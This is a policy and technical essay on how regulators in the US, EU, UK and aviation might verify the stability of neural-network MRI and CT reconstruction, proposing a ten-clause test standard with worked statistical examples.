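The FDA has already finalized its guidance on later changes to a product. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

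Retraining can change a network's stability even when its design stays the same, so a change control plan could require every retrained network to pass the same perturbation tests as the original. The FDA's policy permits such a condition, but a manufacturer could also propose a plan based only on average image quality.

Monitoring after sale is less developed. According to its draft, the FDA generally does not require a performance monitoring plan for a 510(k) product unless the rules for that type of device call for one. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices in use.

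In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing and monitoring. Diffusion models are technically generative, but a reconstruction product built on one has a much narrower job than a chatbot that talks to patients, so it may need different tests.

### Can doctors be relied on to notice errors?

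The FDA recently had to answer this question for another kind of radiology software, when Harrison.ai, a maker of such software, asked it to exempt some products from 510(k) review if their manufacturer already had a clearance for a similar one. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025) describes the products as computer-aided detection, diagnosis and triage devices. These programs analyse finished images, so the petition did not cover reconstruction.

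In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that regulation is holding back useful tools while the United States faces a shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The company proposed monitoring products after sale and training users as safeguards. The RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would cover new products as well as small changes to existing ones.

Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the FDA received more than 45 comments and refused the request on 1 April 2026, partly because a company's earlier success does not guarantee its next product. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA had first put on hold every submission it cleared over several years for one type of detection or diagnosis software. In each case the reasons included problems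 with performance tests or their results, although many of the manufacturers had earlier authorisations.

The petition also claimed that radiologists readily detect changes in performance from the images or through routine testing. The FDA rejected this claim. The true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has contributed to a wrong one. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether a suspicious finding is cancer.

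This reasoning applies more strongly to reconstruction. A radiologist who doubts a detection program can look at the image it analysed, but a reconstruction network produces the image itself, and there is usually no second image to compare it with. The FDA's decision did not address reconstruction, but the agency would find it hard to accept that doctors can catch plausible reconstruction errors after rejecting the same claim for software whose input they can see.

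### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also classifies devices by risk. An MRI scanner generally falls into class IIa and a CT scanner into class IIb, because CT uses ionising radiation. Software that drives a scanner is in the same class as the scanner. In both classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's system before sale. The regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable for its intended use, and requires a clinical evaluation, which can draw on existing data. It sets no numerical limit on how much an image may change when the measurements change.

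The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Manufacturers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The article treats two sources of error separately:

- **Errors and faults:** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system itself or its surroundings. Patient movement and a faulty coil would plausibly count.
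- **Attacks:** The system must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to cause a mistake.

A laboratory cannot test against "appropriate" or "as resilient as possible" until someone turns these terms into measurable requirements, which the EU has largely left to technical standards.

The AI Act originally applied these duties to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, had entered into force and had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products such as medical devices, so their manufacturers gained a year. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in the meantime.

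In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed applying the AI Act's high-risk requirements to medical device manufacturers through additions to medical device law instead of directly. A manufacturer preparing for Article 15 therefore has to follow both the AI Act and medical device law.

The UK has no equivalent of Article 15. Great Britain's device rules date from 2002 and build on older EU directives. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) accepts many devices that have passed an EU assessment, so a notified body's decision can determine what British hospitals are able to buy. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The MHRA works with manufacturers through its AI Airlock programme to find out what evidence AI devices need, but the programme has not produced a stability limit for reconstruction.

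### Is instability only a security matter?

The argument for treating instability purely as a security matter is that random noise will practically never produce a worst-case perturbation, so someone would have to construct one.

That person would need access to the raw measurements before reconstruction and, in attacks like those on VarNet, to the network itself. An intruder with that much access could probably alter the finished image more easily. On this view, restricting access protects patients better than making the network more stable would.

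The argument is convincing for the single worst perturbation, but less extreme changes can also cause harm. In the experiments by Morshuis and colleagues, a small rotation of the knee was enough to make a ligament look torn. Patients move and scanners drift in ordinary use. A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered the raw data, but it can't prevent errors caused by the way a patient is lying.

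If regulators took the security-only view, a manufacturer would submit a description of possible attacks, the results of fuzz and penetration tests, and its protective measures. HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists access controls, input checks and continuous monitoring among the measures the FDA recommends. In February 2026, the FDA also issued final guidance on device cybersecurity in general. A manufacturer could do all of this without measuring how much a small movement or a realistic noise pattern changes an image.

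### Is it a sign of a design fault?

Others argue that if an attack can change a network's diagnosis by slightly changing the data, the network has learned to rely on something fragile, which ordinary inputs may also disturb. On this view, searching for the worst case is a quick way to find weak points, much as engineers test an aircraft part by shaking it harder than any flight would.

This view is most persuasive when another method can recover the correct image from the same perturbed data, as in the 2020 tests by Antun and colleagues. The benefit of training with added noise also supports it.

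Delfino and colleagues take a different position. They describe artefacts, distortions and hallucinations as instabilities that are "intrinsic to the data-driven nature of neural networks" and that no change of design or extra training data can eliminate. This is too broad, because the limits set by the scanner apply to classical methods as well, and better training can reduce overreaction to small changes. (The paper gives its authors' views and is not FDA policy.)

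The design-fault argument is weakest where it links worst-case errors to failures on ordinary inputs. No study has ranked a range of networks by their worst-case errors and then checked whether those with larger errors fail more often on real patients. Darestani and colleagues' results suggest that the two may be only weakly related. VarNet looked slightly less robust than the other methods under attack but did best on real knee injuries. This evidence is weak, because such attacks cannot rank methods reliably.

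If sensitivity to attack is a design fault, some classical methods have it too. On knee images, attacks degraded total variation's reconstructions more than the U-Net's. A regulator that tested only networks for this fault could keep a less stable classical method on the market and reject its replacement.

Under this view, a manufacturer would have to submit:

- searches for the worst case on both the new product and its predicate, with perturbations of the same size and each search designed for the method under test;
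- tests of natural changes, such as rotation, movement, coil faults and different noise levels;
- an explanation of every case in which the network fails but a conventional method recovers the correct image from the same data;
- accuracy results for the same networks;
- a repeat of these tests whenever the manufacturer retrains the network.

This fits the 510(k) system fairly well because it compares the new product with an existing one, but it would not show how many patients either product harms.

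### Instability in a risk analysis

ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The FDA's draft guidance recommends a risk management file and refers manufacturers to this standard. It also quotes an older FDA rule that manufacturers should identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions, so the risk analysis should also cover scans that go wrong.

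A patient's slight movement during a scan could cause a reconstruction network to add a false tear to the image. A radiologist could then mistake the tear for a real one, leading a surgeon to operate. The manufacturer estimates how often misleading images occur and how often they lead to harm. If 1 scan in 2,000 is misleading and a tenth of those lead to harm, the risk of harm is 1 in 20,000 scans.

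The objection is that nobody has measured the first number, and searching for the worst case does not measure it. A manufacturer could enter one in a billion or one in a thousand, and a reviewer would have little basis for disputing either. A made-up probability may be worse than none because it makes the analysis look complete.

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of a harm must still list the possible consequences and use them when it evaluates and controls the risk. But judging by severity alone would not work well. Almost any reconstruction method, including compressed sensing, can in principle hide a tumour, so a rule that considered only the worst consequence could exclude them all.

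An upper limit on the probability that a network changes a diagnosis would be more useful than a guess. Suppose a manufacturer tests a network on 3,000 representative patients under realistic noise and movement, and no diagnosis changes because of the network. The true rate is then below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. For a hospital that performs 20,000 scans a year, that limit allows up to 20 changed diagnoses annually. Lowering it to one a year would require testing about 60,000 patients with no changed diagnoses.

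Few manufacturers could run a reader study of that size before sale. They could combine a smaller study with measures that reduce the risk, such as lowering the maximum acceleration, training with realistic noise, or showing a conventional image alongside the learned one in uncertain cases. Hospital data collected after sale could make the estimate more precise. Worst-case searches would help manufacturers decide which movements, noise patterns and body regions to study first.

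The risk-analysis approach would require a manufacturer to describe the hazard and its possible consequences for patients, give an estimate or upper limit for its probability, and submit the supporting data. The manufacturer would also have to show that its protective measures work and state what risk remains. This is the most useful of the three approaches for reconstruction products because it can include both attacks and design weaknesses as causes of harm, without assuming that every harmful perturbation found in a laboratory will occur in a hospital.

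Its success depends on the reviewer. Under current rules, a manufacturer could list "image artefact" as a hazard, cite one radiologist's favourable rating and call the remaining risk acceptable. To prevent that, a regulator would have to specify which disturbances manufacturers must test and how they must calculate the upper limit.

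## What would a verification standard have to require?

Existing standards require manufacturers to state what a neural network must withstand, set limits in advance and test against them. The main standards set no limits for reconstructed images and do not define what counts as an error in them. A standard for reconstruction would have to specify the smallest finding that an image must preserve, and under what noise. It would also have to specify whether each hazard requires a worst-case guarantee or a statistical one.

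### What existing standards supply

The closest general standards are the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a background report on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers the formal methods that neural-network verifiers use, and acknowledges that these methods can scale poorly.

Part 2 also separates stability (how far the output stays the same when the input changes) from sensitivity (how far it varies). A reconstruction network needs both, because it should ignore noise but show a new tear. One note in Part 2 seems to reverse the meaning of sensitivity, since it describes a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes. "The same output" has an obvious meaning in the introductory example, a classifier that labels a picture "car", but it is less clear for a reconstruction, where any change in the noise alters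 some pixels.

Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and voting on it closed on 28 April 2026. It would require developers to define the expected perturbations, test them separately and in meaningful combinations, and keep testing with data collected in use. Its methods include the multilevel splitting of Webb and colleagues. The draft describes statistical methods as "not sound", so a test that finds no failures does not prove that none exist.

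For performance measures, the draft refers to other documents, which cover tasks such as classification, regression and language processing but not image reconstruction. Its short clause on adversarial robustness counts misclassified inputs, so it does not apply to reconstructions, which have no classes. Developers must set a threshold before the assessment, but the draft gives no values. A network passes if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, with no allowance for sampling error. Ten tests without a failure would satisfy a 1% threshold, although the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. The draft also includes the drop in performance under perturbation as a measure, but a network that erases a lesion both with and without the perturbation shows no drop.

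IEC 62304 governs how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software, including requirements, testing, risk control and changes. It does not cover validation or final release of the device (IEC, 2006), so a manufacturer could follow every step and still have a network that hides tears. When manufacturers assign software to a safety class, they must assume that it will fail. They therefore do not have to guess the probability of failure, but the assumption affects only how rigorous the development process must be.

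The current text of IEC 62304 dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, reported in July 2026 that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its draft second edition, which might not appear until 2029.

Aviation has more detailed guidance for learned components. In a March 2024 concept paper, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks developers to verify a network's stability over its whole operating domain, including edge cases, and to test it on inputs from outside the domain and on "adversarial" cases. EASA calls formal methods promising but "limited to local evaluations". *IPC Project ForMuLA*, by EASA and Collins Aerospace, reports that formal methods can help with several of these objectives but does not recommend particular tools.

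These aviation documents are still changing. EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for comment in June. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposed AI rules. The aviation industry is also writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. When a draft went out for comment in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but the working group's EUROCAE page gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

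*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA's framework gives limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operation into evidence about a network. Medical imaging has the same difficulty, because a tester given only the description "adult knees on this scanner" would not know which knees to collect.

An assurance case can help organise the evidence. It is a written argument that links a safety claim to the facts supporting it. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a template for machine-learning components, from safety requirements through data and training to deployment. For a knee scanner, the main claim might be that faster scans do not cause doctors to miss treatable tears. It would rest on three narrower claims: the measurements contain the tear, the network preserves it, and radiologists see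 it. A reviewer could then see that a stability proof supports only part of the claim about the network. The template does not set the smallest tear that must be visible or the acceptable number of misses.

### Clauses 1 to 3: the scan, the noise and the smallest finding

A specification for fourfold accelerated knee MRI could have ten clauses. The numbers in this one are examples, not recommendations.

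Clause 1 would define the operating domain. It might cover adults without metal implants, scanned on two named 3-tesla scanner models with a named coil and pixels half a millimetre wide. It would also list the covered findings, such as meniscus and cruciate ligament tears. Scanner software can enforce the technical limits by refusing to run the network with other settings. The public fastMRI scans and their injury labels provide some test cases. Nobody has established which differences between patients matter most, and the software cannot detect in advance that a patient has an unlisted disease.

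Clause 2 would specify the forward model and the noise. The manufacturer would tell the assessor which frequencies the scanner measures, how the software estimates each coil's sensitivity, and how much noise to expect. Electronic noise is easy to measure because a scanner can record it without exciting any signal from the patient. Errors from movement or an uneven magnetic field have no agreed distribution, so the clause would set a range, such as 5 degrees of rotation, and limit how far the resulting errors may shift the measurements.

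Clause 3 would specify the smallest finding the network must preserve, such as a round spot 4 millimetres across that differs from its surroundings by a tenth of the brightness range. The spot covers about 50 pixels, and the network would have to show it with at least half its true contrast. Testers can insert such spots into raw data, as GE did with artificial objects in brain scans, and use a model observer to check whether they remain visible. But a real tear is often a thin, irregular line. Surgeons and radiologists would have to decide the smallest tear that would change a patient's treatment.

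### Clause 4: do the measurements contain the finding?

Clause 4 would require proof that the scan records enough to reveal the spot. The same scan can pass or fail this clause depending on the noise model.

Consider a simplified scanner with one coil. An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 unknowns, so fourfold acceleration leaves 25,600 measurements, each treated as one real number. If each has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total size of the noise is about

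0.01 × √25,600 = 1.6

The spot has a size of 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71, in the image. Let its effect on the measurements, ‖Ad‖, be 0.5.

A worst-case criterion allows any noise up to size 1.6. Two knees can then produce the same noisy measurements unless their noiseless measurements differ by more than 3.2. This is the visibility condition for false details. The spot changes the measurements by only 0.5, so it doesn't meet the condition.

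An ideal detector that knows the spot and the rest of the knee reaches the opposite result. It subtracts the measurements expected from the healthy knee, Ax₀, and calculates how much of the remainder matches the spot's pattern:

t = (y − Ax₀) · Ad / ‖Ad‖

On average, t is 0 without the spot and 0.5 with it. Random noise spreads over 25,600 directions and only one of them affects t, so the noise in t has a standard deviation of 0.01. The spot therefore raises the average t by 50 standard deviations. With a cut-off of 0.25, the detector would be wrong less than once in 10^137 scans.

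When applied to electronic noise, the worst-case criterion also wrongly ranks a full scan as further from revealing the spot than a fast one. The full scan has four times as many measurements, so its noise has a total size of 3.2 and the signal must exceed 6.4 to pass. The spot's signal rises only to 0.71. On the fast scan, a spot with the same contrast would have to be at least 18 millimetres across to pass.

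The figure of 50 standard deviations is too optimistic for a real patient, because nobody knows exactly what the healthy knee would look like or where the spot is. Not knowing the position makes little difference. To keep false alarms and misses to 1 in 1,000 each, a detector needs a signal of 6.2 standard deviations if the position is known and 8.7 if it has to search 100,000 positions.

Unknown anatomy can cost much more. If normal differences between knees can imitate 99% of the spot's pattern, the part they cannot imitate has size

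0.5 × √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.07

or 7 standard deviations. That is enough at a known position but not in the search. If they can imitate 99.99%, only 0.7 standard deviations remain and the spot is lost. Clause 4 should therefore require manufacturers to estimate this overlap from full knee scans. Model observers and searches for similar scans offer ways to do it, but there seems to be no published estimate for knee injuries. Iagaru and colleagues' search found no natural matches among more than 16,500 brain slices, so a collection of whole images that size may be too small.

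### Choosing a guarantee for each hazard

A standard would have to require both statistical and worst-case guarantees, because using worst-case guarantees for everything would reject useful scans, and using only statistical ones would rely on probabilities that nobody has measured. A statistical guarantee is right for electronic noise because engineers can measure its distribution. For patient movement, they may know the range but not how often each movement occurs, so a worst-case guarantee over the whole range is safer. An attacker picks the perturbation deliberately, so a probability calculated for random noise doesn't apply.

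| Hazard | What engineers know | Suitable guarantee | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic noise | Its distribution | Statistical | Noise hides the spot in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scans |
| Rotation of the knee | Its range | Worst case over the range | No lost tear at any angle up to 5 degrees |
| Coil fault | A list of likely faults | Worst case over the list | The software detects the fault or the tear survives |
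| Tampering | What access an attacker needs | Worst case, or restricted access | The scanner signs its raw data |
| Disease missing from the test data | Very little | None | The manufacturer makes no claim for that disease |

A standard can also combine the two types, with the worst-case part covering movement and the statistical part covering the random electronic noise added to it. If clause 2 limits the effect of movement on the measurements to 0.1, movement can at worst lower t from 0.5 to 0.4 when the spot is present and raise it from 0 to 0.1 when it is absent. The cut-off of 0.25 is still 15 standard deviations of the random noise away from both 0.4 and 0.1.

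### Clauses 5 to 7: requirements for the network

Clause 5 would require data consistency. Software can calculate the total mismatch between the image and the measurements for every scan, but a false detail may barely change it. If an image is perfect except for a false detail with a signal of 0.1, the total rises from about 1.600 to 1.603. The total normally varies by about 0.007 from scan to scan, so the detail would go unnoticed, although a test for that specific pattern would detect it at 10 standard deviations. The clause should therefore also require a search for lesion-like patterns in the mismatch. Neither check can find a false detail in the null space, and an inaccurate forward model undermines both.

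Clause 6 would require a proved stability bound or a stated failure rate. The spot shows where each is possible. A network that shows it at full contrast turns a difference of 0.5 in the measurements into 0.71 in the image, so its stability constant is at least 1.4. To guarantee that a perturbation of a given size never changes the image by as much as the spot does, the constant must also stay below an upper limit:

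| Size of perturbation | Constant needed for full contrast | Upper limit on the constant | Can a network satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (movement) | 1.4 | 7.1 | Possibly |
| 1.6 (size of the noise) | 1.4 | 0.44 | No |

Accepting half contrast would lower the requirement only to 0.71, still above 0.44. A committee that demanded a worst-case bound for perturbations as large as the noise would exclude every method that shows the spot, including conventional ones.

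The clause could therefore require a proved bound for movement and a maximum failure rate for noise, for example at most 1 lost spot in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Showing this would take about 3,000 independent test cases without a loss. Networks with constrained layers have a bound by design, but it is unclear how much diagnostic detail they would lose at a constant of 5. Verifiers have not yet produced a useful bound for a full-size MRI network.

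Clause 7 would prescribe perturbation tests. For natural changes, testers could rotate each knee in steps of 0.1 degrees, switch off each coil element in turn, add recorded movements, and try these changes in pairs. For worst-case changes, they would search within the limits of clause 2 for the perturbation that most degrades the reconstruction of a labelled injury. They would start each search from several random points and report the worst result for every knee. They would also run the search on a network with a planted failure to show that the search can find it.

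The published attacks on knee images show that adversarial tests are feasible, but they don't establish a passing threshold, because no study has linked worst-case errors to failures in patients. One workable rule is that the network's reconstruction must show any injury that the conventional method recovers from the same perturbed data. Testers should also design perturbations against the conventional method, or the comparison will favor it.

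### Clauses 8 to 10: readers, monitoring and updates

Clause 8 would require a reader study with a separate margin for each finding. The New York University studies show that researchers can do this for common knee injuries. About 250 cases can be enough to test a margin of 5 percentage points, but they are too few to detect a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000. The failure rate in clause 6 therefore has to be estimated mainly from inserted spots and automated reading. The reader study should also test whether the automated readings match those of radiologists.

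Clause 9 would require the software to check every scan's settings, noise level and data mismatch against the approved limits. If any of these fell outside the limits, the technician would repeat the scan in full while the patient was still on the table. With a fast scan of 5 minutes, a full scan of 10 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, false alarms would add only half a minute per patient on average. Available monitors can recognise a grossly unfamiliar scan but cannot detect a missing lesion that leaves no trace in the measurements, and conformal intervals are valid only on average. The clause could also require hospitals to keep the raw data for some months so that a doctor with doubts could request a second reconstruction.

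Clause 10 would require new tests after a software change, even if the trained weights stay the same. For example, engineers may store numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 to make a network faster. In the simplified scanner, an average brightness of 0.3 gives a central measurement of 0.3 × 320 = 96. A common 16-bit format can round this number by up to 0.03, three times the standard deviation of the noise.

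Existing standards are most helpful on how to check a network after its software or hardware changes. The ISO/IEC draft recommends statistical tests after a change of arithmetic or software stack. In its 2024 paper, EASA asks developers to check that converting a network has not harmed its properties, and to examine differences in hardware and mathematical libraries. IEC 62304 supplies a process for controlling changes. A manufacturer could rerun the automated tests overnight on stored raw data. But the standards don't specify how much the images may change before radiologists have to read them again.

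### Who would hold the test data?

If manufacturers hold the test data, they can tune a network to it, even without meaning to. EASA's paper warns that revising a model after a test may invalidate the test set, in which case developers need a new one. For example, a network that misses 1% of lesions has about a 5% chance of finding all 300 in a test set. If a manufacturer tries 20 such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one finds all 300 is about 64%.

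An independent laboratory could keep the test scans and the correct answers secret, run the software itself and report only the results. It would limit the number of attempts and replace some of the scans each year. Manufacturers would keep separate data for development.

Collecting the data is harder for reconstruction than for software that reads finished images, because the laboratory needs raw measurements. These depend on the coil and the scan sequence, so a new coil could make part of the collection obsolete. Each manufacturer also has its own data formats. Manufacturers would therefore have to supply equipment and technical details, while hospitals recruit the patients and the laboratory holds the data. Several hospitals would need to pool their cases to find enough rare injuries.

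### Setting the thresholds

A committee could set thresholds relative to current practice or based on the harm an error causes. A relative threshold is easier to apply. If radiologists miss 5% of a certain type of tear on full scans, the committee might allow 6% on fast ones. Testing that 1-point margin takes about 6,200 cases if the methods disagree in a tenth of them. A 5-point margin would take far fewer cases to test, but it would allow the miss rate to double.

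Thresholds based on harm would differ between findings. Missing a small cartilage defect may delay treatment slightly, while missing a bone tumour could be fatal. The limit for missed tumours should therefore be much lower, but tumours are so rare that a manufacturer may be unable to show that its product meets the limit. The manufacturer could then exclude tumours from the claim, but patients with undiagnosed tumours would still have knee scans. For such diseases, the clinic would need a safeguard outside the network, such as one conventional sequence in every examination.

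Engineers can calculate how much testing it would take to prove that a system meets each threshold. Doctors and patients should help decide how many misses to accept in exchange for a faster scan. The upper confidence limit on the miss rate should have to meet the chosen threshold, whereas the ISO/IEC draft requires this only of the measured rate. The committee should set the threshold before anyone sees the results.

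### What would strict rules cost?

Strict rules could keep patients from getting scans that would help them. Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 knees a year, and a neural network that speeds up scanning raises this to 18,000. If 3% of the 8,000 additional patients have an injury that worsens while they wait, 240 people benefit. If the network causes 1 extra missed injury per 1,000 scans, it harms 18. In this example, a rule that delays the network until its manufacturer has proved a rate of at most 1 extra missed injury per 10,000 scans would do more harm than good.

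The balance depends on what the hospital would use instead. If conventional parallel imaging already allows 15,000 scans a year, the network adds only 3,000 patients, of whom 90 benefit. The comparison should also use real full scans, which are more prone to blurring and other errors from patient movement because they take longer. A standard that compares fast scans only with perfect full scans is biased against the fast ones.

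The objection is weaker for low-dose CT. In the liver study by Njølstad and colleagues, readers found far fewer lesions at about half the highest dose, even with the network. A strict test would have stopped hospitals from using that dose to look for liver metastases, and patients would have been better off. The lower dose might still suit tasks that do not depend on detecting small, faint lesions.

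Rules can also be stricter for some uses than for others, as EASA (2026) recommends for AI tools in aviation. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without such a check. A reconstruction network usually belongs in the stricter group because the doctor has no second image to check against. A hospital that adds a conventional sequence gets a partial check but loses some of the time saved.

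A regulator could therefore approve a network in stages. Requirements that need few patients, such as a stated noise model, perturbation tests and checks after updates, would apply from the start. The first approval would cover common injuries and require a conventional sequence in every examination. Hospitals would also take a full scan of 1 patient in 50, chosen at random. Eight hospitals that each do 20,000 scans a year would together collect 3,200 comparisons a year. If the network lost no injuries in those comparisons, the upper limit on the rate of such losses would be just under 1 in 1,000 patients, and the regulator could consider dropping the conventional sequence. However, the comparisons would include only about three cases of an injury found in 1 patient in 1,000.
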